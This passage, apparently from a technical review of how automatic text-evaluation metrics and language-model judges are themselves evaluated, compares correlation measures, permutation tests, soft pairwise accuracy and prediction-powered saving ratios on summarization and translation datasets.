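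Many of these studies resample only the inputs or responses. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) draws 5,000 bootstrap samples of responses to get intervals for each judge's correlation with human ratings. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) compares how well people agree with one another to how well a judge agrees with them. It resamples items 2,000 times and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the p-values. Both procedures suit conclusions about new responses from the same sources. They are less suited to showing that a judge will rank future models correctly, because they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of systems, which was the larger source of uncertainty in the summarization data.

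In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025), the intervals for most automatic rankings narrowed as the number of inputs grew, but some stayed wide even with all the inputs. The number of items needed depends on the question being tested. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether a model can stand in for a human annotator, and recommends at least 100 items with three human annotations each. Across its 20 datasets, models that passed with 300 items had usually passed with about 100. Separating two good judges would generally take more items than this yes-or-no decision about one model.

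The choice of human raters can matter more than any of the factors above. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compares a language model's scores with ratings from SummEval's two panels, three experts and five crowdworkers, who rated the same 1,600 summaries on four qualities. The model's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' averages and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Narayanan resampled whole articles, each with its 16 summaries, to allow for the grouping of summaries by article. The 95% intervals for the difference in correlation between the panels excluded zero for all four qualities.

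One crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. But the experts' averages predicted the crowdworkers' averages no better than the model did. The system that wrote a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings and about 1% in the crowdworkers', no more than would be expected by chance. If the crowdworkers' ratings were the reference, a test comparing two metrics would have almost no real differences between systems to use.

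The instructions given to annotators can have a similar effect. In the data of Liu and colleagues, ROUGE-1 had a system-level tau of 0.84 with human scores when annotators compared each summary with a reference, and −0.21 when they judged it against the article. Williams' test and the resampling methods all treat each output's human score as fixed, so their p-values do not include this uncertainty. A researcher can check whether a result holds by repeating the comparison with a second panel or another set of instructions, but few datasets include either.

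## Which correlation measures separate metrics best

In 2024, Gao, Hu and colleagues tested how well twelve correlation measures, each pairing one of three coefficients with one of four groupings, separate a fixed set of metrics. Global Pearson was the best, and the two rank coefficients at system level were the worst by a wide margin.

### The experiment

They used six collections of system outputs with human scores. In four of the collections, people had rated each output on several qualities, such as coherence and fluency. Each quality counts as a separate dataset, which makes 30 in all.

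| Collection | Task | Datasets | Systems | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Summarization | 4 | 16 | 100 |
| WMT23 Chinese–English news | Translation | 1 | 16 | 376 |
| WebNLG 2020 | Turning data into text | 5 | 16 | 178 |
| HANNA | Story writing | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| MANS | Story writing | 2 | 5 | 200 |
| USR | Dialogue | 12 | 5 | 60 |

Of the 32 metrics, 14 were established ones such as BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore. The other 18 were language-model judges, one for each combination of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o), three rating scales (1–5, 1–10 and 0–100) and two sampling methods. Each judge either gave one answer without randomness or averaged ten randomly sampled answers. Of the 496 possible pairs of metrics, 153 consist of two language-model judges.

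For each correlation measure on each dataset, they tested all 496 pairs of metrics with the permutation test that swaps two metrics' scores output by output. This test had the most power in Deutsch and colleagues' study of summarization metrics. Each test used 1,000 shuffles, and the p-value was the share of shuffles that produced a larger gap between the two correlations than the real one, in either direction. The measure's score is the mean of the 496 p-values, and a lower score is better. If the metrics did not differ at all, the score would be about 0.5.

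A second calculation scores how stable each measure's ranking of the metrics is. It splits the inputs into random halves, keeps all the systems in both, ranks the 32 metrics on each half, and computes Kendall's tau between the two rankings. The average tau over 1,000 splits is the measure's ranking consistency. A consistency of 0.774 means that about 89% of metric pairs are in the same order in both halves.

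### Results for the twelve measures

These are averages over the 30 datasets:

| Grouping | Mean p-value: Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Consistency: Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.107 | 0.118 | 0.125 | 0.774 | 0.770 | 0.753 |
| Input level | 0.128 | 0.150 | 0.149 | 0.768 | 0.738 | 0.739 |
| Item level | 0.168 | 0.180 | 0.192 | 0.653 | 0.643 | 0.618 |
| System level | 0.136 | 0.339 | 0.381 | 0.698 | 0.485 | 0.486 |

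Global Pearson leads on both scores, and its lead does not come from a few unusual datasets. It had the lowest mean p-value of the twelve measures on 17 of the 30 datasets, and a lower one than input-level Pearson on 25. But the next four measures are all within 0.03 of it, and the dataset matters far more than the choice among these five. Global Pearson's mean p-value was 0.035 on the translation data and 0.540 on a dialogue dataset that rates how well replies use the facts supplied. Its ranking consistency on that dialogue dataset was −0.08, so ranking the metrics on half the inputs gave no information about their ranking on the other half. System-level Pearson had the lowest mean p-value there, at 0.209.

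Gao, Hu and colleagues summarize their results by ranking the groupings in a fixed order: global, input, item, then system level. This order is correct for Spearman, Kendall and the average of the three coefficients, but not for Pearson. With Pearson, system level has a lower mean p-value than item level (0.136 against 0.168) and a higher consistency (0.698 against 0.653).

System-level Pearson's advantage over item-level Pearson in mean p-value comes mostly from the six HANNA datasets and the difficult dialogue dataset. Without those seven, the means are nearly equal, at 0.150 for system level and 0.152 for item level. So the data do not establish that system-level Pearson is better, but they give no reason to rank it lower.

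Replacing Pearson with Kendall raises the mean p-value by 0.018 under global grouping, 0.021 at input level and 0.024 at item level, but by 0.245 at system level. System-level grouping therefore performs poorly in this experiment mainly when it is used with rank coefficients.

### Why rank coefficients do badly at system level

Gao, Hu and colleagues offer no theory of these differences and list this as a limitation. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) attribute the weak discriminative power of system-level measures to the small number of systems. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Pearson is computed from the same few system averages and separates metrics much better.

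A likely reason is that a rank coefficient can take few distinct values when there are few systems. Five systems form ten pairs, so without ties Kendall's tau can take only 11 values, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Spearman's ρ can take 21. Even if the 32 metrics were spread as evenly as possible over tau's 11 values, 31 pairs of metrics would have the same tau. Most metrics agree with people better than chance, and if all 32 fell on the six values from 0 to 1, at least 70 pairs would be tied. Under global grouping, the same five systems with 60 inputs give 300 outputs and 44,850 pairs, so two metrics rarely get exactly the same tau.

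When two metrics have the same correlation, the gap between them is zero, so the p-value is the share of shuffles that produce any gap. That share is usually large. A stricter version of the test, which also counts equal gaps, would make the p-value 1.

If this explanation is right, rank coefficients should lose the most where there are the fewest systems. Averaging the published results separately for small and large sets of systems shows this pattern:

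| Measure | Mean p-value, 5 or 6 systems (20 datasets) | Mean p-value, 16 systems (10 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| System-level Pearson | 0.152 | 0.104 |
| System-level Spearman | 0.397 | 0.223 |
| System-level Kendall | 0.441 | 0.263 |
| Global Pearson | 0.130 | 0.061 |
| Global Kendall | 0.138 | 0.099 |

Every measure does worse on the smaller datasets, most of which also have fewer inputs. At system level, Kendall also falls further behind Pearson, by 0.29 with five or six systems compared with 0.16 with sixteen. Under global grouping, the gap is below 0.04 in both cases.

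The six datasets from Topical-Chat, one half of the USR dialogue collection, are the most extreme case. System-level Pearson and Kendall used the same averages for five systems, but mean p-values were 0.10 to 0.16 for Pearson and 0.60 to 0.71 for Kendall. Kendall's values are worse than the 0.5 expected from metrics that do not differ. Many exact ties would produce values this high. Ranking consistency was 0.66 to 0.78 for Pearson and 0.09 to 0.18 for Kendall.

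Exact ties matter less as the number of systems grows, and they don't fully explain why Kendall's tau separates fewer pairs of metrics than Pearson's *r*. Gao, Sicilia and Shi list the correlations of 31 metrics for English–German at WMT22, which had 14 systems. The metrics have 31 different values of *r* but only 14 of tau, and 30 of the 465 pairs have exactly the same tau. In their significance tests, Kendall separated 159 fewer pairs than Pearson, and exact ties can account for at most 30 of those.

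Much of the remaining loss probably comes from nearly equal systems. Tau changes only when two systems swap places, and with 14 systems each swap changes it by 0.022, however close the two systems are. Shuffling the scores moves every system's average a little, so nearly equal systems swap places at random. These swaps widen the gaps between metrics that arise by chance, which makes a real gap harder to distinguish. Pearson's *r* hardly changes when two nearly equal systems swap places.

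### Finer scores from language-model judges

Ties also arise among individual scores. A language-model judge that answers once on a scale from 1 to 5 can give only five different scores. Averaging *n* answers allows 4*n* + 1 different scores, which is 13 for three answers and 41 for ten. Gao, Hu and colleagues call this number the score granularity. SummEval's human scores average three annotators' ratings on a five-point scale, so they can take 13 values, and the WMT23 human scores can take 251.

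They varied the number of answers from one to ten for each of the three OpenAI models, using the 1–5 and 1–10 scales, on SummEval and the WMT23 data. Under most correlation measures, the judge's correlation with human scores rose as its scores became finer-grained. The correlation barely changed with system-level grouping, or with Kendall under any grouping.

The judges in the main experiment show a similar pattern. The table gives their average results over the datasets on the 1–5 scale:

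| Judge | Answers averaged | Share of ties | System-level correlation | Item-level correlation | Global correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 10 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

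Repeated sampling makes the scores finer-grained, but it also averages out some of the randomness in the model's answers. Either effect could raise the correlation, so the experiment with real judges cannot show that granularity is responsible.

A simulation avoids this problem. Gao, Hu and colleagues generated continuous human and metric scores for 16 systems and 100 inputs, with correlations typical of GPT-4 Turbo. They then cut the scores into different numbers of categories, which changed the granularity but not the amount of randomness. The results broadly matched those from the real judges, which suggests that granularity has an effect of its own. However, the simulated scores are somewhat artificial because the cut-off points all lie near the average score. About half of the scores or more therefore fall into the top or bottom category, regardless of the number of categories.

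Gao, Hu and colleagues count the flat results for system-level and Kendall measures as a fault. They argue that a judge with fewer possible scores than the human raters has a limited ability to evaluate, so its correlation with their scores should rise until it has as many possible scores as they do. They make no prediction for judges with more possible scores than the raters.

The argument is weak for system-level measures. A system's average over 100 inputs can take 401 values even if each score is a whole number from 1 to 5, so coarse scores hardly limit the comparison of systems. A flat result is then correct, and it means that one answer per output is about as good as ten for ranking systems, at a tenth of the cost.

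The complaint is stronger for Kendall, because τ-b can fail to rise when a judge improves. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of outputs, none of which people scored equally. With coarse scores, it gets 45 pairs right and 15 wrong and ties the other 40, so τ-b is 0.39. Finer scores break the 40 ties, 24 of them correctly, which is better than chance. The judge now gets 69 pairs right and 31 wrong, but τ-b falls slightly to 0.38. The denominator of τ-b shrinks when a metric gives tied scores, so the coarse judge is penalized little for its 40 ties.

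Ties in a judge's scores hide usable information. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared ways of turning a model's probabilities for each possible score into a single judgment. When methods that give whole-number scores rated two responses equally, the probability-weighted average score still identified the better response with useful accuracy. When those methods did not produce a tie, they were about as accurate as the weighted average.

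The argument is weaker for human ratings. In *A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation Framework with Automatic Benchmark and Better Interpretability*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2025) questioned whether SummEval's 13 possible averages represent 13 levels of quality. They had people compare pairs of summaries again. The new judgments agreed with the old order 88% of the time when the two ratings were neighbouring whole numbers, such as 1 and 2, but only 42% of the time when one was a fractional average, such as 1 and 4/3.

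That comparison is not quite fair, because the whole-number pairs were a full point apart and the others only a third of a point. Smaller differences are harder to see even when they are real. Still, if the fractional averages are mostly noise, a judge gains little from scores as fine as the human ones, and matching their granularity is a poor test of a correlation measure.

### Replication on translation data

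Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) provide a partial replication. They count the metric pairs that differ significantly at the 0.05 level on six translation datasets, each with 11 to 17 systems and more than 1,000 inputs. All the measures except those in the last two columns are based on Pearson correlation. PDP, the measure DiIanni and Deutsch proposed, correlates score differences between translations of the same input.

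| Dataset | Input level | PDP | Global | Item level | System level | System-level Spearman | System-level Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT22 English–German | 91% | 87% | 78% | 77% | 76% | 61% | 42% |
| WMT22 English–Russian | 89% | 86% | 76% | 73% | 81% | 66% | 62% |
| WMT22 Chinese–English | 93% | 90% | 82% | 82% | 86% | 75% | 68% |
| WMT23 English–Chinese | 91% | 90% | 88% | 75% | 88% | 75% | 73% |
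| WMT23 Japanese–English | 85% | 81% | 81% | 79% | 65% | 45% | 46% |
| WMT24 Czech–Ukrainian | 85% | 79% | 75% | 76% | 78% | 69% | 66% |

Rank coefficients are again weak at system level on every dataset. System-level Pearson again does well, separating more pairs than item-level Pearson on four of the six datasets and more than global Pearson on three. But global Pearson no longer ranks first, because input-level Pearson separates more pairs on all six datasets (89% of pairs overall, against 81%).

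A plausible cause of the reversal is that the two papers used different tests. The 2026 paper swapped all of an input's scores together, while the 2024 paper swapped each output's score separately. The change of task does not explain the reversal, because global Pearson had a lower mean p-value than input-level Pearson (0.035 versus 0.077) on the one translation dataset in the 2024 experiment.

The 16 translations of one sentence share that sentence's difficulty, so an error in how a metric reflects difficulty affects all 16 scores. Swapping outputs separately treats these translations as independent. Global Pearson depends partly on how well a metric tracks difficulty, so its p-values would be too small under this test. Input-level Pearson compares only translations of the same sentence, so its p-values should be less affected.

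PDP's results fit this explanation. PDP is global Pearson computed after subtracting each input's average score, which removes the effect of input difficulty, and it separated at least as many pairs as global Pearson on all six datasets. However, neither paper ran both tests on the same data, and one counted significant pairs while the other averaged p-values. Global Pearson's lead over input-level Pearson is uncertain until someone runs that direct comparison.

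Evidence for the stability of global Pearson is more consistent. Gao, Sicilia and Shi drew random samples of 100 to 1,000 inputs and compared the ranking of metrics on each sample with the ranking on the full dataset. Global Pearson and PDP gave some of the most stable rankings, which is consistent with tests by DiIanni and Deutsch in which both were robust to random noise.

### Limits of the comparison

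Both permutation tests and the split-half calculation keep the set of systems fixed, so the p-values leave out the uncertainty from having only five systems. This makes system-level Pearson in particular look better at separating metrics than it otherwise would. Its mean p-value of 0.136 measures how well it separates metrics on these five systems, and would probably be much higher if the test allowed for new ones. The system-level bootstrap of Deutsch and colleagues, which has almost no power, suggests this.

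The 30 datasets are not all independent, because most are different ratings of the same outputs. USR alone supplies 12 of them. The metrics also overlap, because many of the judges differ only in their rating scale or sampling. Some pairs of these judges may not really differ, and such pairs raise the mean p-value of every correlation measure. Stronger judges would tie exactly more often at system level, because with five systems, every judge that orders all ten pairs of systems as people do gets a tau of 1.

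The mean p-value also does not show how many pairs of metrics differ significantly. Gao, Hu and colleagues show this by plotting the sorted p-values for each dataset, but they did not correct them for multiple testing. Even if no two metrics differed, about 25 of the 496 pairs would fall below 0.05 on average.

In a 2025 paper, Hu and colleagues, who include everyone who wrote the 2024 paper, describe the earlier analysis as concerned only with stability. They instead score judges separately on assigning outputs to the right coarse rating and on ordering outputs of similar quality. On SummEval, Gemma 2 27B ranked first of seven language models at ordering similar outputs and fifth at assigning ratings. The ordering scores ranged only from 81% to 84%, so its first place means little, but the rating scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

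## Pairwise accuracy and its successors

Kendall's tau at system level usually separates fewer metrics than Spearman's ρ or Pearson's *r*. From 2021 to 2023, WMT still ranked translation metrics by pairwise accuracy, which is tau on a different scale, to limit the influence of outliers. Newer measures are designed to separate metrics better.

### How WMT's measure changed

WMT has evaluated metrics every year since 2007. Thompson and colleagues trace its main system-level measure and the reasons for each change:

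| Years | System-level measure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2013 | Spearman's ρ | Makes fewer assumptions about the scores than Pearson's *r* |
| 2014–2020 | Pearson's *r* | Takes into account how far apart misordered systems are |
| 2021–2023 | Pairwise accuracy | Limits the influence of outliers and matches the choice between two systems |
| From 2024 | Soft pairwise accuracy | Takes the uncertainty of each comparison into account |

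WMT gave up Pearson's *r* because one very bad system can inflate it. For example, four good systems have average human scores of 80, 79, 78 and 77, and a very bad one has 40. A metric scores them 77, 78, 79, 80 and 40. It reverses the order of the four good systems, but *r* is 0.99 because nearly all the variation comes from the bad system. Of the ten pairs, the metric correctly orders only the four that include the bad system, so its pairwise accuracy is 0.40.

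Pairwise accuracy ignores how far apart misordered systems are, so the change to it brought back the problem that had led WMT to drop Spearman's ρ.

Soft pairwise accuracy has been WMT's system-level measure since 2024. Lavie et al. used it in 2025, along with tie-calibrated accuracy for individual segments. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on Tencent's translation models that reproduces some of the official WMT results, describes soft pairwise accuracy as the official 2026 measure for systems and PDP as the one for segments. PDP, which DiIanni and Deutsch proposed, is the correlation of score differences.

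The *Speech Translation Metrics track* at IWSLT, a speech-translation competition, uses soft pairwise accuracy at the system level. *TQLite* (2026), which introduces a translation metric for real-time use, still reports plain pairwise accuracy and avoids correlations because they are sensitive to outliers and small samples. Pairwise accuracy reduces the influence of outliers, but it relies on the same small sample of systems as a system-level correlation.

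### Pairwise accuracy and Kendall's tau

Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs in which the metric and people prefer the same system. If they agree on *C* of *P* pairs and there are no ties, they disagree on the other *P* − *C*. Kendall's tau is then

$$\tau = \frac{C - (P - C)}{P} = 2\,\frac{C}{P} - 1 = 2\,\mathrm{PA} - 1$$

The two measures therefore always rank metrics in the same order.

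Pairwise accuracy is also as coarse as tau. The 14 systems for English–German at WMT22 form 91 pairs, so accuracy can take only 92 values, from 0/91 to 91/91. Most of these values go unused because metrics generally do better than chance and cluster in a narrow range. The 21 metrics that Thompson and colleagues compared had accuracies from 0.626 (57 correct pairs) to 0.813 (74 correct pairs). That range contains 18 possible values, but the metrics took only 11 of them, and five metrics had the same score.

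### Soft pairwise accuracy

Soft pairwise accuracy compares two p-values instead of checking whether the metric picks the same winner as the human scores. For systems *i* and *j*, $p^h_{ij}$ is the one-sided p-value for *i* being better according to the human scores, and $p^m_{ij}$ is the corresponding p-value according to the metric. In a permutation test with 1,000 shuffles, each p-value is the share of shuffles in which *i*'s lead over *j* is at least as large as in the real data. A value near 0 means that *i* is clearly better, near 1 that *j* is clearly better, and near 0.5 that the test does not separate them.

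The measure averages the agreement between the two p-values over all pairs:

$$\mathrm{SPA} = \binom{N}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \left|p^h_{ij} - p^m_{ij}\right|\right)$$

Rounding every p-value to 0 or 1 before using this formula gives ordinary pairwise accuracy. The table shows how much the rounding matters for four possible pairs of systems:

| Human p-value | Metric p-value | Situation | Pairwise accuracy | Soft pairwise accuracy |
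|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.40 | Same winner, but only people are confident | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | Same winner, but only the metric is confident | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | Different winners, neither confident | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | Different winners, both confident | 0 | 0.06 |

Pairwise accuracy gives full credit in the first case, although the metric's ranking could easily be due to chance. It gives no credit in the third case, although the human and metric scores both show that the systems are nearly equal. Soft pairwise accuracy also limits the influence of outliers. Once a system is bad enough for its p-values to reach 0 or 1, making it worse does not change the metric's soft pairwise accuracy.

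Thompson and colleagues suggest that rounding acts like random noise added to soft pairwise accuracy. If so, removing it should leave the metrics in a similar order but make more of the differences between them significant. They tested every pair of metrics on six datasets, swapping all of an input's scores together:

| Dataset | Pairs of metrics | Significant with pairwise accuracy | Significant with soft pairwise accuracy |
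|---|---|---|---|
| WMT22 English–German | 210 | 108 | 163 |
| WMT22 Chinese–English | 210 | 150 | 177 |
| WMT22 English–Russian | 190 | 88 | 133 |
| WMT23 English–German | 276 | 171 | 206 |
| WMT23 Hebrew–English | 300 | 180 | 224 |
| WMT23 Chinese–English | 300 | 186 | 229 |

The gain averages 31% and ranges from 18% for Chinese–English at WMT22 to 51% for English–German and English–Russian the same year. The number of significance clusters, the groups into which WMT sorts metrics, rose by 40% on average. For English–German at WMT22, it rose from five to eight.

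These tests would be very slow with standard software, because every shuffle of two metrics' scores requires a new p-value for every pair of systems. Thompson and colleagues measured 40 milliseconds per p-value, so comparing two metrics on 14 systems with 1,000 shuffles would take about two hours. They made the calculation more than a thousand times faster by reusing the same random swaps for all system pairs. The p-values are then no longer independent, but this matters little when they serve only as levels of confidence.

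Soft pairwise accuracy was also more stable than pairwise accuracy. When Thompson and colleagues removed some systems at random, the metrics' soft pairwise accuracy scores stayed closer to their full-set values on all six datasets. When they varied the number of segments, soft pairwise accuracy gave narrower confidence intervals for two strong metrics, xCOMET and MetricX-23.

The significance tests are stronger evidence than the narrow intervals. When the p-value from human ratings is 0.5, meaning that people cannot separate the two systems, every metric gets at least 0.5 for that pair. This compresses the range of scores, which can narrow the intervals even if the measure doesn't separate metrics better. The different scores for all 21 English–German metrics are also weak evidence, since adding a little random noise to pairwise accuracy would break its ties too.

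### Problems with comparing p-values

Gao, Sicilia and Shi object that p-values are neither effect sizes nor calibrated probabilities, and call soft pairwise accuracy a heuristic measure of agreement. A p-value depends on the number of inputs as well as on the gap between the systems. The score for a pair of systems can therefore change a great deal when only the number of inputs changes.

Suppose people prefer system A by 0.05 standard deviations of the per-input differences. One metric also prefers A, by 0.15 standard deviations, and another prefers B by 0.05. Under a normal approximation with these average gaps, the pair contributes:

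| Metric | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A by 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Prefers B by 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

With 100 inputs, soft pairwise accuracy gives the metric that prefers the wrong system almost as high a score as the one that prefers the right system. With 10,000 inputs, each metric's score equals its ordinary pairwise accuracy. Adding inputs moves almost every p-value towards 0 or 1, so on a very large test set soft pairwise accuracy becomes nearly as coarse as the measure it replaced.

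The measure can also penalize a metric for being more precise than people. A metric might find the same gap between two systems as the human ratings but with half the scatter, because it lacks the annotators' random errors. If the human gap is one standard error from zero, the metric's gap is two standard errors from zero. The p-values are then 0.16 and 0.02, so the metric scores 0.86, while a metric with as much scatter as the human ratings would score 1. Thompson and colleagues argue that a metric should match people's confidence as well as their preferences. That is reasonable when people are unsure because the two systems are similar, but less reasonable when they are unsure because only a few annotators rated the translations.

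For the same reason, scores from different datasets are hard to compare. For example, a metric that always gives a p-value of 0.5 gives no information about which system is better, yet it scores about 0.5 if people confidently separate every pair and 0.75 if the human p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The 2026 results in *Hy-MT3* show how little may separate the best metrics in practice. They are averages over eight language pairs:

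| Metric | Soft pairwise accuracy (systems) | PDP (segments) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransRubric | 0.920 | 0.744 | 0.832 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.924 | 0.736 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.920 | 0.735 | 0.828 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 | 0.736 |

TransRubric, Tencent's own metric, uses a language model, here Gemini 3.6 Flash, to check each translation against a list of criteria. It leads Gemini 3.6 Flash alone by 0.002 but is slightly behind it on soft pairwise accuracy. The report concludes that TransRubric outperforms the other metrics, but it gives no significance test for the comparison. The gap between these language models and chrF, which only counts character sequences shared with a reference, is much larger for segments than for systems.

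### Using a metric to reduce human ratings

The measures described so far score a metric by its agreement with people about which system is better. Gao, Sicilia and Shi instead ask how much human work a metric can save if people still rate some of the translations. Their method adapts prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique from 2023 that combines a small set of reliable measurements with a large set of easily obtained predictions.

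People rate both systems on *L* inputs, and the metric scores those inputs and *U* others. Let $H_j$ be the human score difference between the two systems on input *j*, and $F_j$ the difference under the metric. The estimate of the true human difference is

$$\hat\delta = \bar{H}_L + \lambda\left(\bar{F}_U - \bar{F}_L\right)$$

where the bars are averages over the inputs that the subscript names, and λ is a weight. The first term is the ordinary estimate from human ratings. The second uses the metric to correct for luck in which inputs people rated.

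Suppose people rate 100 segments, and system A leads by 2.0 points. By the metric's scores, A leads by 3.0 points on the same segments but by only 2.4 on 1,000 others, so A apparently does better than usual on the rated segments. With λ = 0.5, the estimated lead falls to 2.0 + 0.5 × (2.4 − 3.0) = 1.7 points.

This method avoids the bias that makes comparisons by metric alone unreliable. If the metric scores A five points too high on every segment, $\bar{F}_U$ and $\bar{F}_L$ both rise by five and the estimate stays at 1.7. More generally, the two averages have the same expected value, so the correction is zero on average and the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. The metric's scores can be on a different scale from the human ones, since λ converts between them.

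The best λ is the one that minimises the variance:

$$\lambda^{*} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(H, F)}{(1 + L/U)\,\mathrm{Var}(F)}$$

Substituting it into the variance of the estimate gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\delta) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(H)}{L}\left(1 - \frac{U}{L+U}\,\rho^2\right)$$

where ρ is here the Pearson correlation between $H_j$ and $F_j$ across inputs. The factor outside the brackets is the variance with human ratings alone. If the metric scores far more inputs than people do, *U*/(*L* + *U*) is close to 1 and the variance falls by ρ².

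Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of ratings, ρ² is also the share of ratings the experimenter can save without losing precision. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of ratings needed by about 25%, for example from 152 rated inputs to about 114. A correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9%, and halving it requires a correlation of 0.71. With 80 rated and 800 unrated inputs, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by 23%, slightly less than the 25% limit.

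Random errors in the human ratings also cap the saving. If these errors account for 40% of the variance of $H_j$, even a metric that predicts the true difference on every input has a ρ² of only 0.6. Gao and colleagues do not model annotator disagreement separately and mention this as a limitation.

They tested the method on translation data from WMT22 to WMT24 by hiding some of the human ratings. Adding MetricX scores to the remaining ratings consistently gave more power to detect differences between systems than using those ratings alone. Both MetricX and BLEU narrowed the confidence intervals, though MetricX narrowed them much more, and the intervals still contained the true difference close to 95% of the time. Using the same inputs for both systems still helped, since separate inputs would have increased the variance by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

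The guarantees are weaker when people rate only a few inputs. The experimenter must estimate λ from the rated inputs, so the resulting estimate is no longer exactly unbiased and its calculated variance can be too small. In simulations with few ratings, a test based on the normal distribution could produce too many Type I errors. Gao and colleagues therefore developed a permutation test, which was more reliable but had less power. It assumes that the human and metric differences are jointly symmetric around their averages. One of their simulations used a heavy-tailed but symmetric distribution, which meets this assumption. The skewed differences that Urbano found in search evaluations would be a harder case.

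### The saving ratio

The same calculation produces a meta-metric. For each pair of systems, one correlates the human and metric differences across inputs and squares the result. The average over all pairs is the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio (PPSR):

$$\mathrm{PPSR} = \binom{N}{2}^{-1} \sum_{p<q} r_{pq}^2$$

Here $r_{pq}$ is the correlation for systems *p* and *q*. For three systems with pairwise correlations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the ratio is (0.36 + 0.25 + 0.09)/3, or 0.23. With this metric, people would need to rate about 23% fewer inputs on average. The saving would range from 9% to 36% depending on the pair, so the average is a rough guide for comparing only two of the systems. In resampling experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the ratio correlated strongly with the ratings actually saved.

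The ratio does not depend on which system a metric scores higher on average. Suppose A's human scores minus B's are 1, 3, −1 and 1 on four inputs, and the same differences in the metric's scores are −2, 0, −4 and −2. People rate A higher by an average of 1 point and the metric scores B higher by an average of 2, so the metric's pairwise accuracy on this pair is 0. But the metric's difference is 3 points below the human one on every input, so the correlation is 1 and the metric could save nearly all the human ratings.

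System-level correlations use only the systems' averages, while the saving ratio uses only the variation around them, so it is unsurprising that the two rank metrics very differently. Gao and colleagues found that the saving ratio's rankings were closer to those from segment-level measures, especially PDP.

They also counted how many pairs of metrics each of five system-level measures separates on the six translation datasets, again swapping all of an input's scores together:

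| Dataset | Pairs of metrics | Saving ratio | Pearson | Soft pairwise accuracy | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT22 English–German | 465 | 412 | 355 | 306 | 284 | 196 |
| WMT22 English–Russian | 435 | 373 | 354 | 314 | 289 | 270 |
| WMT22 Chinese–English | 465 | 422 | 402 | 358 | 348 | 315 |
| WMT23 English–Chinese | 561 | 507 | 493 | 440 | 423 | 409 |
| WMT23 Japanese–English | 595 | 500 | 389 | 338 | 266 | 272 |
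| WMT24 Czech–Ukrainian | 300 | 247 | 234 | 225 | 208 | 197 |

Soft pairwise accuracy beats both rank coefficients on every dataset. Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy are equivalent without ties, so the last column can also be used to check the gain over pairwise accuracy that Thompson and colleagues reported. Soft pairwise accuracy separates 22% more pairs than tau on average, ranging from 8% to 56%. This confirms the improvement, though it is smaller than the original 31%.

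However, soft pairwise accuracy separates fewer pairs than Pearson's *r* on all six datasets. Thompson and colleagues could not have found this because they compared it only with pairwise accuracy. Over the six datasets, Pearson separates 2,227 of the 2,821 pairs, soft pairwise accuracy 1,981 and Kendall 1,659. WMT therefore lost considerable discriminative power when it moved from Pearson to pairwise accuracy, and the soft version recovers a little over half of that loss. WMT had dropped Pearson because of outliers, and these counts do not measure sensitivity to outliers.

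The saving ratio separates the most metric pairs on every dataset, 13 to 111 more than Pearson. This is probably because it uses the score differences on more than a thousand individual inputs, while the other measures in the table start from 11 to 17 system averages or from p-values for the differences between those averages.

Of the five system-level measures, the saving ratio also produced the most stable rankings of the metrics when Gao and colleagues used random samples of inputs. This experiment and the significance tests both kept the systems fixed, so they favour a measure whose precision comes from having many inputs. How much the ratio would change with a different set of systems remains untested.

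## Whether the most discriminative measure is the right one to use

Researchers who propose a new meta-metric often recommend it because it separates more metrics. Thompson and colleagues, for example, call soft pairwise accuracy "more discriminative and therefore more useful" than pairwise accuracy.

A more discriminative measure helps developers choose between metrics. If five metrics tie, as they did under pairwise accuracy for English–German at WMT22, a developer cannot tell which one to adopt. If the ranking changes with every sample of inputs, it is a poor guide to the next sample. A more discriminative measure also needs fewer human ratings, which are expensive. If one measure's gaps between metrics are twice as large relative to their standard errors as another's, it needs about a quarter as many rated inputs to separate the same metrics.

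These are all benefits of precision, but a precise measure can still measure the wrong thing. A meta-metric that ranked metrics alphabetically would produce no ties, give the same ranking on every sample and need no human ratings. Researchers can show that such a measure is flawed by finding cases where it gives a clearly wrong result.

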